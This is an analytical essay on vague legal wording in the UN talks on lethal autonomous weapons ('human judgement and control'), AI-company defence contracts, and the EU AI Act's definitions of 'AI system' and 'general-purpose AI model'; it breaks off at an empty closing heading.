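The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes two kinds of partial agreement. Judges often agree on how a case should end without agreeing on a general theory. People drafting constitutions often accept a principle, such as free speech, without agreeing on what it entails in particular cases. Sunstein mainly defended the first kind. The governments in Geneva mostly have the second kind. They accept that control matters but might not agree whether a particular mission has enough of it.

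Political scientists have argued, less charitably, that legislators write vague laws to avoid divisive decisions. In *The Nonmajoritarian Difficulty* (1993), Mark Graber argued that elected politicians often invite judges to decide questions that would split their own parties. George Lovell found the same habit in US labour law in *Legislative Deferrals* (2003). The Clayton Act of 1914 declared that human labour is not a commodity, and the union leader Samuel Gompers called it a Magna Carta for workers. In 1921 the Supreme Court read the Act so narrowly that unions gained little from it, and members of Congress could blame the judges.

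When a statute is vague, somebody has the authority to decide what it means. But the weapons convention has no court, and each government interprets the text for its own forces.

A rough calculation shows why both sides might accept a vague text. Suppose supporters of a strict duty gain 10 if the strict reading prevails and lose 2 if the loose one does, because a loose text lets governments claim that they have dealt with the problem. Opponents gain 4 from the loose reading and lose 10 from the strict one. Having no text is worth 0 to both sides. If p is the probability that the strict reading prevails, supporters accept when 10p − 2(1 − p) > 0, which means p above 1/6. Opponents accept when 4(1 − p) − 10p > 0, which means p below 2/7. If everyone puts the chance at one in five, both sides sign without either being misled. A court that favoured the strict reading would push p above 2/7, and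 opponents would refuse to sign. Supporters would gain most from an authority able to settle the meaning, but under a consensus rule, having that authority could prevent the text from passing.

### Two phrases and a compromise

Article 36 brought "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. Every government promises to keep humans in control, so the group wanted them to say how much control is enough. In later papers, it answered that the weapon must be predictable, its user must have accurate information about it and the surroundings, a person must be able to intervene in time, and someone must be accountable. The group applies these conditions to individual attacks, not just to a campaign as a whole.

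In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a treaty to secure "meaningful human control" over a weapon's critical functions. Campaigners still use the phrase. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) calls such control a condition of meaningful accountability, and the ICRC used the phrase in the headline of *Autonomous weapons* (2026), issued during the November conference.

The United States prefers the wording of its own Directive 3000.09, under which designers must allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 working paper, the US delegation explained that the appropriate level varies by weapon, by setting and even by function within one weapon, and that the phrase does not require manual control. The delegation preferred "judgment" to "control", arguing that an operator who approves every strike by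 reflex at the press of a button has plenty of control but exercises hardly any judgment.

For some years the Group adopted neither side's phrase. Its 2019 guiding principles refer to "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms, and to a responsible chain of "human command and control". In the Chair's later phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", the Americans could recognise "appropriate" and "human judgement", and the campaigners could recognise "human control". The Chair submitted a background paper on the phrase in 2025, which Reaching Critical Will lists, and delegations were still debating what the phrase meant that September.

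The table shows what a commander would be expected to do under each wording when using a munition that searches for radars over a set area for four hours. The last row uses the measures in the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, which are addressed to states and phrased with "should".

| Wording | Before launch | During the four hours |
|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful human control", as Article 36 explains it | Know how the munition behaves and what lies near any radar it may find; reduce the area and time until that knowledge holds for each attack | Be able to intervene in time |
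| "Appropriate levels of human judgment", under the US directive | Decide how, when, where and why to use it, with appropriate care and within the law of war | No fixed task; the munition must stop or ask for input if it cannot keep to the intended time and area |
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control", December 2025 | Have a human assess the legal obligations; limit the targets, area, duration and number of attacks | Be able to switch it off in time, or rely on a self-destruct or similar mechanism; prevent software from significantly changing the mission by itself |

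A careful commander would do much the same under all three. They differ if the crew loses radio contact after ten minutes. On Article 36's reading, the commander probably should not have planned a mission that continues without the link, because nobody can then intervene. Under the American wording, the judgement exercised at launch may be enough. The December draft calls for deactivation "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction, so a munition that destroys itself after four hours would satisfy that measure even if nobody could recall it.

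### What happened to the compromise

A draft of November 2024, as Digital Watch summarises it, would have prohibited the use of weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. By December 2025 the drafters had removed the prohibition but kept the phrase, changing only the order of "control" and "judgement". The new draft said that such judgement and control "is needed" to ensure compliance with international law, and listed measures by which states "should" provide it. If the difficulty had been the phrase's meaning, the drafters would have had more reason to rewrite the phrase than to remove the ban.

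Varella (2026) reports in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* that the United States also refused the phrase "human control" at the March session and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations rejected this as too weak. Opponents of "control" argued that the term does not appear in existing humanitarian law. Pakistan replied that governments should ask whether the safeguards meet the challenges of this century, not whether the words are old.

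The draft that went into the final session still contained a good deal of practical detail. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), paragraph 36 called for a responsible chain of command, limits on the scale, time, area and number of attacks, and a means of deactivating the weapon. Only a human could change the weapon's targets and mission parameters. The ICRC warned that this level of detail "must not be lost". It also wanted the limit to purely military targets restored, giving the example of a bus that carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes.

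On 3 September the Chair circulated a revised text and asked delegations to treat the paragraph on judgement and control as a compromise. They negotiated it at an informal meeting that evening, so the public transcripts do not show what each delegation conceded. A week later he presented the result to the committee preparing the November conference. The United Nations' machine transcript of the committee meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records him describing a requirement of "control and human judgment", with an account of how people exercise them and some supporting measures.

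Panama regretted that the adopted text lacked ethical considerations and some practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. France's list of missing elements included limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Even so, Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

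The new word order matters because "human" naturally applies to both nouns in "human judgement and control" but only to the second in "control and human judgment". Under the new wording, a government could argue that software which keeps a munition inside a set area provides the control. Human Rights Watch had foreseen this problem on 1 September and asked the Group to link "human" to both words. The Americans, who had refused "human control" in March, could accept "control" on its own.

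Governments were already interpreting the result differently at that preparatory meeting. France, speaking through an interpreter, said the report reaffirmed that humans exercise control over autonomous systems. Italy read it as recognizing "human judgment and control", exercised directly or indirectly. The United States praised the paragraphs on "control and human judgment" as an advance in collective thinking. Russia called human control important but said that states should decide its "specific forms and methods" for themselves. A government can accept a phrase, as Russia did, if it remains free to decide what the phrase means.

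On 3 September, before the adoption, the British delegation welcomed "careful language" that signalled the text's diplomatic origin, according to the United Nations transcript. It said it expected lawyers and technical experts elsewhere to discuss what the principles meant.

### Türkiye puts its reading on record

A government that accepts an ambiguous text can state its own interpretation before another becomes established. Türkiye did this on 4 September. Its delegation had prepared a statement to read at the adoption but, because of the timetable, delivered it shortly before the final evening meeting. The United Nations transcript records the statement at length.

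Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" beyond existing humanitarian law, and do not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It understood sub-paragraph 36(d) to permit autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. On this reading, the commander of the radar-hunting munition has the same duties as before the Group met.

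Türkiye also read the word "must", which appears in several other paragraphs, as binding a state only to the extent of obligations it already has. It noted that it has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and denied that its consent amounted to recognising the paragraphs as customary law, which can bind states that never signed a treaty. It added that the Group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument, although many of the governments accepting the same report wanted it for that purpose.

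The Chair agreed to put Türkiye's statement on the record, and no other delegation answered it before he suspended the meeting. He had just read out the Group's understandings of the characterisation but offered none of "control and judgement", so Türkiye's interpretation of those words was the only one recorded at that meeting.

Türkiye's 2026 statement has modest legal weight for now, because the report is not a treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, however, interpreters may consult the preparatory work when a treaty's wording is ambiguous. If these paragraphs reappear in a protocol, Türkiye can cite its statement. The tactic can also fail. If France was right that the final report omitted the limits on changing mission parameters, Türkiye had interpreted a sub-paragraph that was no longer in the text by the end of the evening.

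### Human control in a contract

A few weeks before the March session, the US Defense Department pressed the AI company Anthropic to change its terms, which prohibited the use of its model, Claude, for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons operating without human oversight. When Anthropic refused, the government designated it a "supply chain risk".

In the statements that Varella quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the most advanced AI "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons and said that the oversight they would need does not exist. He did not complain that "fully autonomous" was unclear. The company wanted a limit that its customer did not want, so the case supports the view that parties fight over duties more than definitions.

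A rival company, OpenAI, announced its own agreement with the department within hours. Under the reported terms, the department will not use the AI system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The restriction therefore depends entirely on what other texts require. Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the US government has said does not mean manual control, so a department lawyer could argue that the condition is seldom met. The department can also change what the contract forbids by rewriting its own policy, without reopening the contract. The wording let OpenAI cite a limit on autonomous weapons while the department kept much of the power to set that limit.

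### Useful and empty vagueness

The best argument for the September wording is that it gives later negotiators a common draft. The Group has built on its vague texts before. India said the new elements built on the eleven principles of 2019 and made them more concrete, and the 2023 report already included a call for states to limit targets, duration and area when necessary. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch wanted much stronger rules but still urged governments to adopt the draft. Open wording also allows for changes in technology. A rule requiring a person to approve every target would be clear, but it would forbid existing ship defences that have to fire before anyone could give approval.

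But a text that everyone reads differently creates no shared duty. Russia and Türkiye can comply without changing what they do. Austria warned the preparatory committee of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Some of these interpretations will also carry more weight than others. Under the Vienna Convention, the practice of a treaty's parties can guide its interpretation where that practice shows they agree on its meaning. Governments that field autonomous weapons will produce most of the practice, and those without such weapons must object case by case or risk appearing to consent.

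Later events support the critics on the main point. In November, governments that had accepted the September wording blocked a mandate for a binding treaty. In *Killer robots*, Foulkes (2026) reported that this outcome fell short of hopes for legally binding rules. The vague text had not brought these governments any closer to agreement on the duty, but it may have helped keep them in the talks. That has some value if the major military powers would have ignored a treaty made elsewhere.

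A vague legal duty can still have substance. Under Additional Protocol I, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive" in relation to the military advantage. The term has no numerical threshold, but military manuals explain it, legal advisers apply it to planned strikes, and in the 2003 Galić case a war crimes tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected. Lawyers disagree about borderline cases but agree that destroying a crowded hospital to kill one sentry is unlawful.

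"Control and human judgment" needs at least one forbidden case of that kind. A good candidate is a munition with no time limit, no boundary and no means of deactivation, which would have failed the measures in the December draft on almost any reading. If states may choose their own forms and methods of control, as Russia maintains, even this munition might pass unless existing law already forbids it. If the least willing signatory reads the phrase as excluding nothing, it sets no common limit, though individual governments may still hold themselves to stricter ones.

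Detailed measures can give a rule content even when its general wording stays vague. In a paper arguing for a treaty, the ICRC (2026) presents limits on targets, area, duration and scale as the way for operators to keep control and judgement. An inspector can check a four-hour limit without defining control. The removal of such measures is therefore a greater loss than the removal of the word "meaningful", although campaigners felt that loss too. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists an event on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" held during the final session.

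Governments could also clarify the phrase by showing how they apply it. At the preparatory meeting, the United States proposed voluntary exchanges on how states carry out their legal obligations when using these weapons, and India wanted a forum to discuss how they apply the agreed elements. Such discussions would add little if governments only made general statements of policy. The UN's disarmament research institute used a better format in four workshops during the September session, where delegates worked through realistic missions and the legal questions they raised. If governments published their answers to the same set of missions, anyone could see whether they agreed on where control had been lost.

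## How the EU decided what counts as an AI system

Unlike the Geneva text on weapons, the EU's AI Act has a court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, with the final say on what it means. Companies that break the Act face fines. The law-making procedure also differs. The European Commission proposes a law, and then the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the elected Parliament each amend it and negotiate a common text. Neither needs unanimity, so a single government that disliked the definition of an "AI system" could not stop the law.

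The European Commission, Parliament and Council each wrote a different definition of an AI system, then agreed on a fourth. Meeting the definition creates few duties on its own. The AI Act bans some practices and puts its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and lending. The Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) state that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. But the Act's bans and requirements don't apply to software outside the definition, even if a bank uses it to refuse loans.

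### From a list of techniques to the OECD's wording

In April 2021 the Commission proposed to cover software that pursues human-defined objectives, produces outputs that influence its surroundings, and was built with a technique listed in Annex I. The annex, which Boone (2023), in *The challenge of defining artificial intelligence in the EU AI Act*, reproduces, had three entries:

- (a) machine learning;
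- (b) logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which reason from rules that human specialists have written down;
- (c) "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimisation methods".

The Commission would have had the power to amend the list without new legislation.

Entry (c) caused most of the disagreement. Nearly all software does some searching, optimising or statistics, so the researcher Patrick Glauner warned that the Act would cover practically any program, present or future. *The legal concept of artificial intelligence* (Trincado Castán, 2024) describes a split in the responses to the proposal. Intel, IBM and the trade association DigitalEurope thought the definition too broad. Estimates of compliance costs were disputed and ran from about €5,000 to €400,000. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, thought the definition too narrow, because an automated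 decision can harm people whatever technique it uses. Some academics wanted the law to cover all software and be called a "Software Act".

The narrowest version appeared in a March 2022 draft opinion of the Parliament's legal affairs committee. It kept machine learning and optimisation but dropped logic-based systems, on the ground that opaque and unpredictable behaviour comes from learning. This would have excluded medical expert systems. Critics replied that these systems can be just as dangerous, because a user is more likely to follow bad advice that comes with a plausible explanation.

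The Council adopted its position in December 2022. It deleted the annex and required a system to have "elements of autonomy" and to infer how to achieve its objectives using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The European Parliament's research service says in its official timeline, *Artificial intelligence act*, that the Council "narrowed down" the definition. The change was smaller than it looked, because most of entry (c) moved from the annex to a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret a law. Recital 6a of the Council's text, reproduced in Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023), counted logistic regression, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation as methods of machine learning.

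A sentence in recital 6 narrowed the Council's text by excluding systems that use "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". This removed ordinary office and accounting software. The text still covered expert systems, although people write their rules, because the program combines those rules to reach conclusions that nobody wrote down.

According to a news report that Boone cites, by March 2023 Parliament's negotiators were instead ready to settle on the OECD's definition. The full Parliament adopted a version of it in June. This version named no techniques and did not require a system to infer anything. Parliament wanted wording that other countries would accept and that would cover a broad range of systems. In recital 6a, it warned that simpler techniques such as decision trees could leave legal gaps that the Act needed to address. In another recital,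 it said that "learning, reasoning or modelling" distinguishes AI from simpler software, but its definition required none of the three.

Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. Article 3(1) follows the structure of Parliament's text. It takes "infers" from the Council, restores "content" to the list of outputs, and adds a phrase about adaptiveness from the OECD's November 2023 revision. The table shows how each text would classify five products, on the most natural reading of the text with its recitals.

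| Product | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network that reads X-rays | In | In | In | In |
| Expert system for medical diagnosis | In | In | In | In |
| Credit score based on a regression fitted to past loans | In | In | Probably in | In |
| Chess program that searches through moves by fixed rules | In | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
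| Spreadsheet that averages sales figures | Arguably in | Out | Unclear | Out |

### Seven elements

The European Commission divides Article 3(1) into seven elements and explains each in its guidelines. Most of them exclude next to nothing.

| Element | The Commission's explanation | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on hardware and software, including quantum and biological computers | Work done without a computer |
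| Designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy | Has some independence from human involvement | Systems that people operate entirely by hand |
| May exhibit adaptiveness after deployment | Can learn while in use, but need not | Nothing |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | Has goals that a developer coded or that arise from its data or behaviour | Almost nothing |
| Infers how to generate outputs | Relies on machine learning or on logic- and knowledge-based techniques | Software that only carries out rules written by people |
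| Outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Produces results of these kinds | Almost nothing |
| Can influence physical or virtual environments | Affects objects, data flows or other software | Almost nothing |

The autonomy element has a very low threshold. Under the guidelines, a system is independent enough if a person types in the input and the system produces an output that nobody "explicitly and exactly specified". A pocket calculator meets that threshold. Unlike the Geneva text, the AI Act names no functions that a system must perform without a human, so the delivery robots in the invented city would count as AI systems however many people supervised them. The Commission also calls the capacity to infer "key" to a system's autonomy, so autonomy adds little as a separate test.

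Boone had noticed a similar problem with the list of outputs in the OECD's revised text. He asked what meaningful set of systems would fall outside the list, because it is introduced with "such as" and includes "content". The final Act also uses both terms in its list.

The remaining element is "infers". In the everyday sense, a spam filter infers from the words in an email whether it is spam. But every program derives outputs from inputs, so this sense alone would not separate AI from a spreadsheet. Recital 12 of the Act adds a second sense, the ability to derive models or algorithms from data, which the European Commission ties mainly to the building phase. Developers give the filter thousands of emails that people have labelled, and the software works out which patterns indicate spam. The finished filter still counts as AI even if it never learns again, because the seven elements need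 not all be present throughout a system's life.

This interpretation brings back part of the list that the negotiators had deleted. Recital 12 names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as techniques that enable inference, and these were entries (a) and (b) of the old annex. Trincado Castán, writing before the Act's adoption, read them only as examples, because the recital introduces them with the word "include". On that reading, using a new technique would not take a system outside the Act. The Commission, however, labels the two "AI techniques" and organises its account of inference around them, so a company with a novel method can at least argue that the Act does not cover it. In practice, coverage depends largely on how developers built the system, even though Article 3(1) appears to define AI systems by what they can do.

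### What the guidelines exclude

The European Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts. In them, the Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically and rules out any exhaustive list of the systems it covers or excludes. It nevertheless describes four groups of software that fall outside the definition, and concedes that some of them can infer "in a narrow manner".

Basic data processing covers databases that sort and filter records, ordinary spreadsheets, and software that displays sales figures without recommending what to do about them. Classical heuristics are problem-solving shortcuts that programmers fix in advance, as in a chess program that evaluates positions without having learned from past games. Simple prediction includes forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average. The last group is systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation,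 such as machine learning that approximates part of a weather simulation to make the simulation run faster.

The reasons for these exclusions are hard to reconcile. For the optimisation group, the guidelines treat long-established use as a sign that a system does no more than basic data processing. Yet they count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, and the best-known, MYCIN, dates from 1972. They also list "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based techniques, but exclude the chess program, which works by searching. How long people have used a method is also a poor guide to the harm it can do.

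The test for simple prediction excludes any system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". Taken literally, this would exclude even a large neural network from the Act if it predicted no better than an average. The Commission probably did not intend this result, since its examples all concern averages and similar baselines, but the wording permits it.

### A credit score

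Suppose a bank has records of 50,000 past loans, each marked as repaid or defaulted. It uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find the weights that best fit those records. The software arrives at

z = −3 + 0.8 × (missed payments) + 2 × (debt ÷ annual income)

and converts z into a probability of default with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). An applicant with two missed payments and debts equal to half her income has z = −3 + 1.6 + 1 = −0.4, so p is about 40%. An applicant with no missed payments and debts of 30% of income has z = −2.4, and p is about 8%. The bank refuses anyone above 20%.

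Under the 2021 proposal, the bank's credit-scoring model counted as an AI system under both entry (a), as supervised machine learning, and entry (c), as a statistical approach. It also meets Article 3(1) on a plain reading, because it runs on a computer and produces a score that no employee specified, using weights the software derived from data. Credit assessment is one of the Act's high-risk uses, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so the model would need risk management, documentation and human oversight.

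The guidelines leave it unclear whether the bank's model is an AI system. Their description of supervised learning, which uses a spam filter as its example, fits the model exactly. But paragraph 42 excludes systems that improve or approximate established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". If that phrase gives examples of excluded systems, the bank's model is not AI. The next sentence supports this reading, since it says that "those models" can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. If the phrase instead describes the older methods that the excluded systems speed up, the bank's model still counts as AI, because it does not speed up another method.

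The case for counting the bank's software as an AI system is stronger. The passage's heading refers to improving optimisation, and its examples are about weather simulation and satellite bandwidth. The European Commission defines basic data processing as involving no "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage, whereas the bank's software learned its weights. Lenders have used logistic regression for decades, so excluding it would remove many of the systems that the entry on credit assessment most obviously describes. A bank's lawyer could still cite paragraph 42 in good faith, and the doubt will last until a court rules or the Commission rewrites the paragraph.

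Suppose instead that a committee of loan officers had chosen the same weights from experience. The program would be identical, but it would not be an AI system, because natural persons alone defined its rules. An inspector could not tell the two apart by testing them and would have to ask where the weights came from. If the committee had started from a fitted regression and then rounded the weights, even that question might have no clear answer.

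Boone's approach would avoid the problem. Before the guidelines came out, he argued that the most useful test is whether a system makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and one of his examples was software that decides who gets a loan. His test would cover both versions of the bank's program. It would also cover a lot of trivial software, such as the program in a thermostat that decides when to turn on the heating. Boone responds that most such systems would count as low-risk and face minimal regulation.

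Trincado Castán defends the opposite view. He argues that because the Act assesses risk by how people use a system, its definition can concentrate on what makes software AI, and other laws can then borrow that definition. He also argues that legislators who wanted to regulate all software could have used an existing legal definition of software. This explains the drafters' choice but does not help the refused applicant, for whom the source of the weights makes no difference. Data protection law gives her some protection whether or not the software is AI. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under that law if a lender relies on it heavily.

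### Whether the dispute delayed the Act

In November 2023 Boone called disagreement over the definition "one of the core factors inhibiting the finalisation" of the AI Act. He points out that each institution had completely replaced the previous definition. This is good evidence that the definition was hard to write, but he doesn't identify any meeting or vote that was delayed because of it. Three competing versions of an article are also normal in EU lawmaking.

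The timing suggests that other issues determined how long the negotiations took. Parliament had turned to the OECD's wording before the three-way negotiations began in June 2023. The negotiators may then have waited for the OECD's revision, which appeared on 8 November. But that month they were also still divided over foundation models, the large models behind chatbots, for which France, Germany and Italy wanted self-regulation. Waiting for the OECD therefore probably did not delay the Act. The Act took almost 32 months from proposal to political agreement, compared with about 47 for the EU's data protection regulation and 16 for its Digital Services Act. The laws differ in many ways, so this comparison is rough, but the AI Act was not unusually slow.

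The dispute changed the Act's reach mainly in borderline cases. It removed spreadsheets and other conventional programs that the 2021 list arguably covered. Expert systems stayed in, although the legal affairs committee's draft would have excluded them, and the coverage of neural networks was never in doubt. Companies that had complained about entry (c) got much of what they wanted, and the guidelines may have excluded logistic regression as well.

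### The postponement of 2026

The Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as lending. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys. The amendment gave the bank 16 more months, a far longer delay than anyone has shown the argument over the definition to have caused. The bank may have longer still, because a model already in use when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly.

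The official reasons, given in the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), are that technical standards and guidance arrived late and that member states were slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the Act. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of Parliament, gives much the same account. Neither explanation mentions the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1), which the amending law left unchanged.

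The lawmakers' stated reason has independent support. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The Commission first proposed that the duties start only after it had confirmed that standards and compliance tools were available. If it had simply wanted a delay, it would have had little reason to tie the dates to the standards. The Council and Parliament rejected this proposal in favour of fixed dates, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

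Opposition to the duties played a part too. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a note of 17 April 2026 to the member states' ambassadors, traces the amendments to EU leaders' call for action on two reports about Europe's competitiveness. It also lists the five political questions that were still open, one of which concerned a definition other than that of an AI system.

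AI inside a regulated product can be high-risk if it is a "safety component". Parliament wanted to move all the product laws concerned to a part of the Act where the high-risk rules mostly do not apply directly. The Council refused, and its presidency offered a package that included a new definition of "safety component". The Council stated in the note that the purpose was "to clearly reduce the number of AI systems that are regulated as high-risk". In the published recitals, the EU puts more weight on clarity, but adds that the old definition risked making too many systems high-risk.

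Under the new text, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software that stops lift doors closing on someone meets this definition. Software that groups passengers to shorten their waits does not, but it still counts if its failure would endanger people, because the lawmakers also kept a functional test. In the end, only the machinery law moved to the other part of the Act.

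The negotiators thus changed this definition so that fewer products would carry the duties, as the rival explanation predicts. The change affected which products the rules will cover but had no visible effect on when the rules start. Uncertainty about scope may still have contributed indirectly to the postponement. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by February 2026 on which systems are high-risk, and the Commission missed that deadline. The recitals mention late guidance without specifying which, so the official record does not show how much these guidelines mattered. However, the guidelines concern the meaning of "high-risk" and would have been just as necessary if everyone had agreed from the start on what an AI system is.

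## From "foundation model" to "general-purpose AI model" in the EU AI Act

The argument over what counts as an AI system moved some borderline software in and out of the AI Act. A second argument, over whether developers of the large models behind chatbots would have any binding duties, put the whole law at risk in November 2023.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by intended purpose, meaning the use for which a provider supplies a system. It classed software for screening job applicants as high-risk, but not software for recommending songs. This suits products sold for one job, but a developer might sell access to a language model without naming a purpose. If a recruitment firm then used the model to build a CV-screening tool, the firm would have had to meet all the high-risk requirements, including describing training data it had never seen. The developer, which had the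 data, would have had no such duties because its model had no intended purpose to classify.

### A system or a model

A Council draft of November 2021 deliberately left this gap open, so selling a general-purpose system would not by itself have brought anyone under the Act. France, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2022, reversed this approach. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reports that the French text covered systems designed for tasks such as image and speech recognition, even if they were released as open-source software. "General-purpose" here meant useful in many settings, as a speech recogniser is to call centres, courts and carmakers, even though it performs only one task.

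The Council kept this category in its position of December 2022. According to Futurium's *Council of EU*, some high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems that might become part of high-risk ones, but only after an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation, had specified how. A provider could also avoid the requirements by excluding, in good faith, all high-risk uses in its instructions. BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, still objected that broad regulation of such systems "defies the logic of the risk-based approach".

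OpenAI released ChatGPT six days before the Council adopted its position. Parliament was still working on its own, and in June 2023 it chose a different category, the "foundation model", a term that Stanford University researchers had coined in 2021. Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* quotes Parliament's definition, under which a model had to be "trained on broad data at scale", "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". Parliament wrote developers' duties into the law itself, which would have required them to assess and reduce foreseeable risks, document their models and register them. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act proposals introduce new obligations for foundation models* called this perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts.

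The choice of "model" over "system" mattered more than the choice between "foundation" and "general-purpose". A rule about systems applies to a usable product, while a rule about models applies to the developer before anyone has built one. Parliament wanted to regulate models because other companies can build countless products on one foundation model, and a fault in it may spread to all of them.

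### The paper of November 2023

In autumn 2023, negotiators were moving towards a graduated scheme with stricter rules for the most powerful models. France, Germany and Italy then turned against it under pressure from their domestic AI companies, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were building such models.

On 18 November the governments of Italy, France and Germany circulated *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a two-page paper. They wrote that the Act should regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such". Binding rules would apply to general-purpose systems, while developers of foundation models would follow codes of conduct. The only mandatory element was a model card giving details such as the number of parameters, the intended use, known limitations and the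 results of bias and security tests. There would be no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the codes during an observation period, the EU could add sanctions after an impact assessment.

The three governments asked for "clear and precise" definitions, but they used "foundation model" throughout without defining it or complaining that anyone misunderstood it. Their objections to "un-tested norms" and a "two-tier approach" were about duties. Their only proposal about definitions was to distinguish models from general-purpose systems, which would have moved the binding duties from the developer back towards the recruitment firm.

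The argument for regulating uses rather than models was reasonable, because the same model can write poems and screen job applicants, and only the second use obviously calls for regulation. However, a recruitment firm using the model cannot inspect its training data or retrain it, so a law that regulates only uses puts the burden on the party less able to carry it.

The dispute held up the talks. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that a graduated compromise now seemed less likely. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had suggested on 15 November that leaving foundation models to later implementing acts might unblock the talks, though he did not want that outcome. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU's AI Act* (2023), the lack of progress led people to ask whether the Act would be ready by the end of the year, or even before the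 European elections of June 2024. The negotiators reached a deal three weeks after the paper, so opposition to duties delayed the talks by a matter of weeks.

### What the two sides traded

The new name appears in a note of 28 November 2023, published by the Council of the European Union, in which the Spanish presidency set out a compromise for the member states' ambassadors. It proposed rules for "general-purpose AI models", a term that combines the Council's "general-purpose" with Parliament's "model". The presidency said it did this to make the approach "technology-neutral".

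| Text | What it covers | Main duties | Stricter tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council, December 2022 | General-purpose systems that may be used in high-risk ones | Some high-risk requirements, once an implementing act adapts them | None |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Foundation models | Assess and reduce risks; document and register the model | None, but extra duties for generative models |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | General-purpose systems; models only through codes of conduct | Model cards, with no sanctions at first | Opposed |
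| Council presidency, 28 November 2023 | General-purpose models, with separate rules for systems | Evaluate and document the model; respect copyright; mark generated content | Presumed above 10^26 operations or 10,000 business users |
| Final Act | General-purpose models | Document the model; respect copyright; summarise the training data | Presumed above 10^25 operations, or by Commission decision |

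Neither side seems to have given up anything for the name. The press release on the December deal between the Council and the European Parliament still referred to "foundation models", with a stricter regime for "high impact" ones, so the negotiators probably cared little which term the text used.

They did bargain over the duties. Parliament kept binding rules on models, and the two tiers survived. In return, the presidency offered what it called "only very limited obligations", which developers could meet by following a code of practice. The codes resemble what the three governments had wanted, except that the duties behind them are legally binding. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* places the outcome close to a compromise the European Commission had suggested between the presidency's graduated approach and the three governments' codes of conduct.

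The upper tier changed again before the final text. The presidency's draft required every developer of a general-purpose model to evaluate it, but the Act requires this only in the upper tier. The compute threshold for that tier fell from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. By outside estimates, training OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of the time, had taken about 2 × 10^25, which is above the Act's threshold but below the draft's. The number of business users stopped being an automatic trigger and became one of the criteria the Commission may consider. These changes gave Parliament's side a wider upper tier and smaller developers lighter duties.

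The change of category also altered which borderline models the law covers. A developer can no longer avoid the law by saying that it did not design its model for generality. But a model must now be capable of performing many tasks, rather than only adaptable to them. Google's BERT, a 2018 language model that the Stanford researchers gave as an example of a foundation model, probably fails the enacted test because it usually needs further training for each task.

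### What the Act asks of a model

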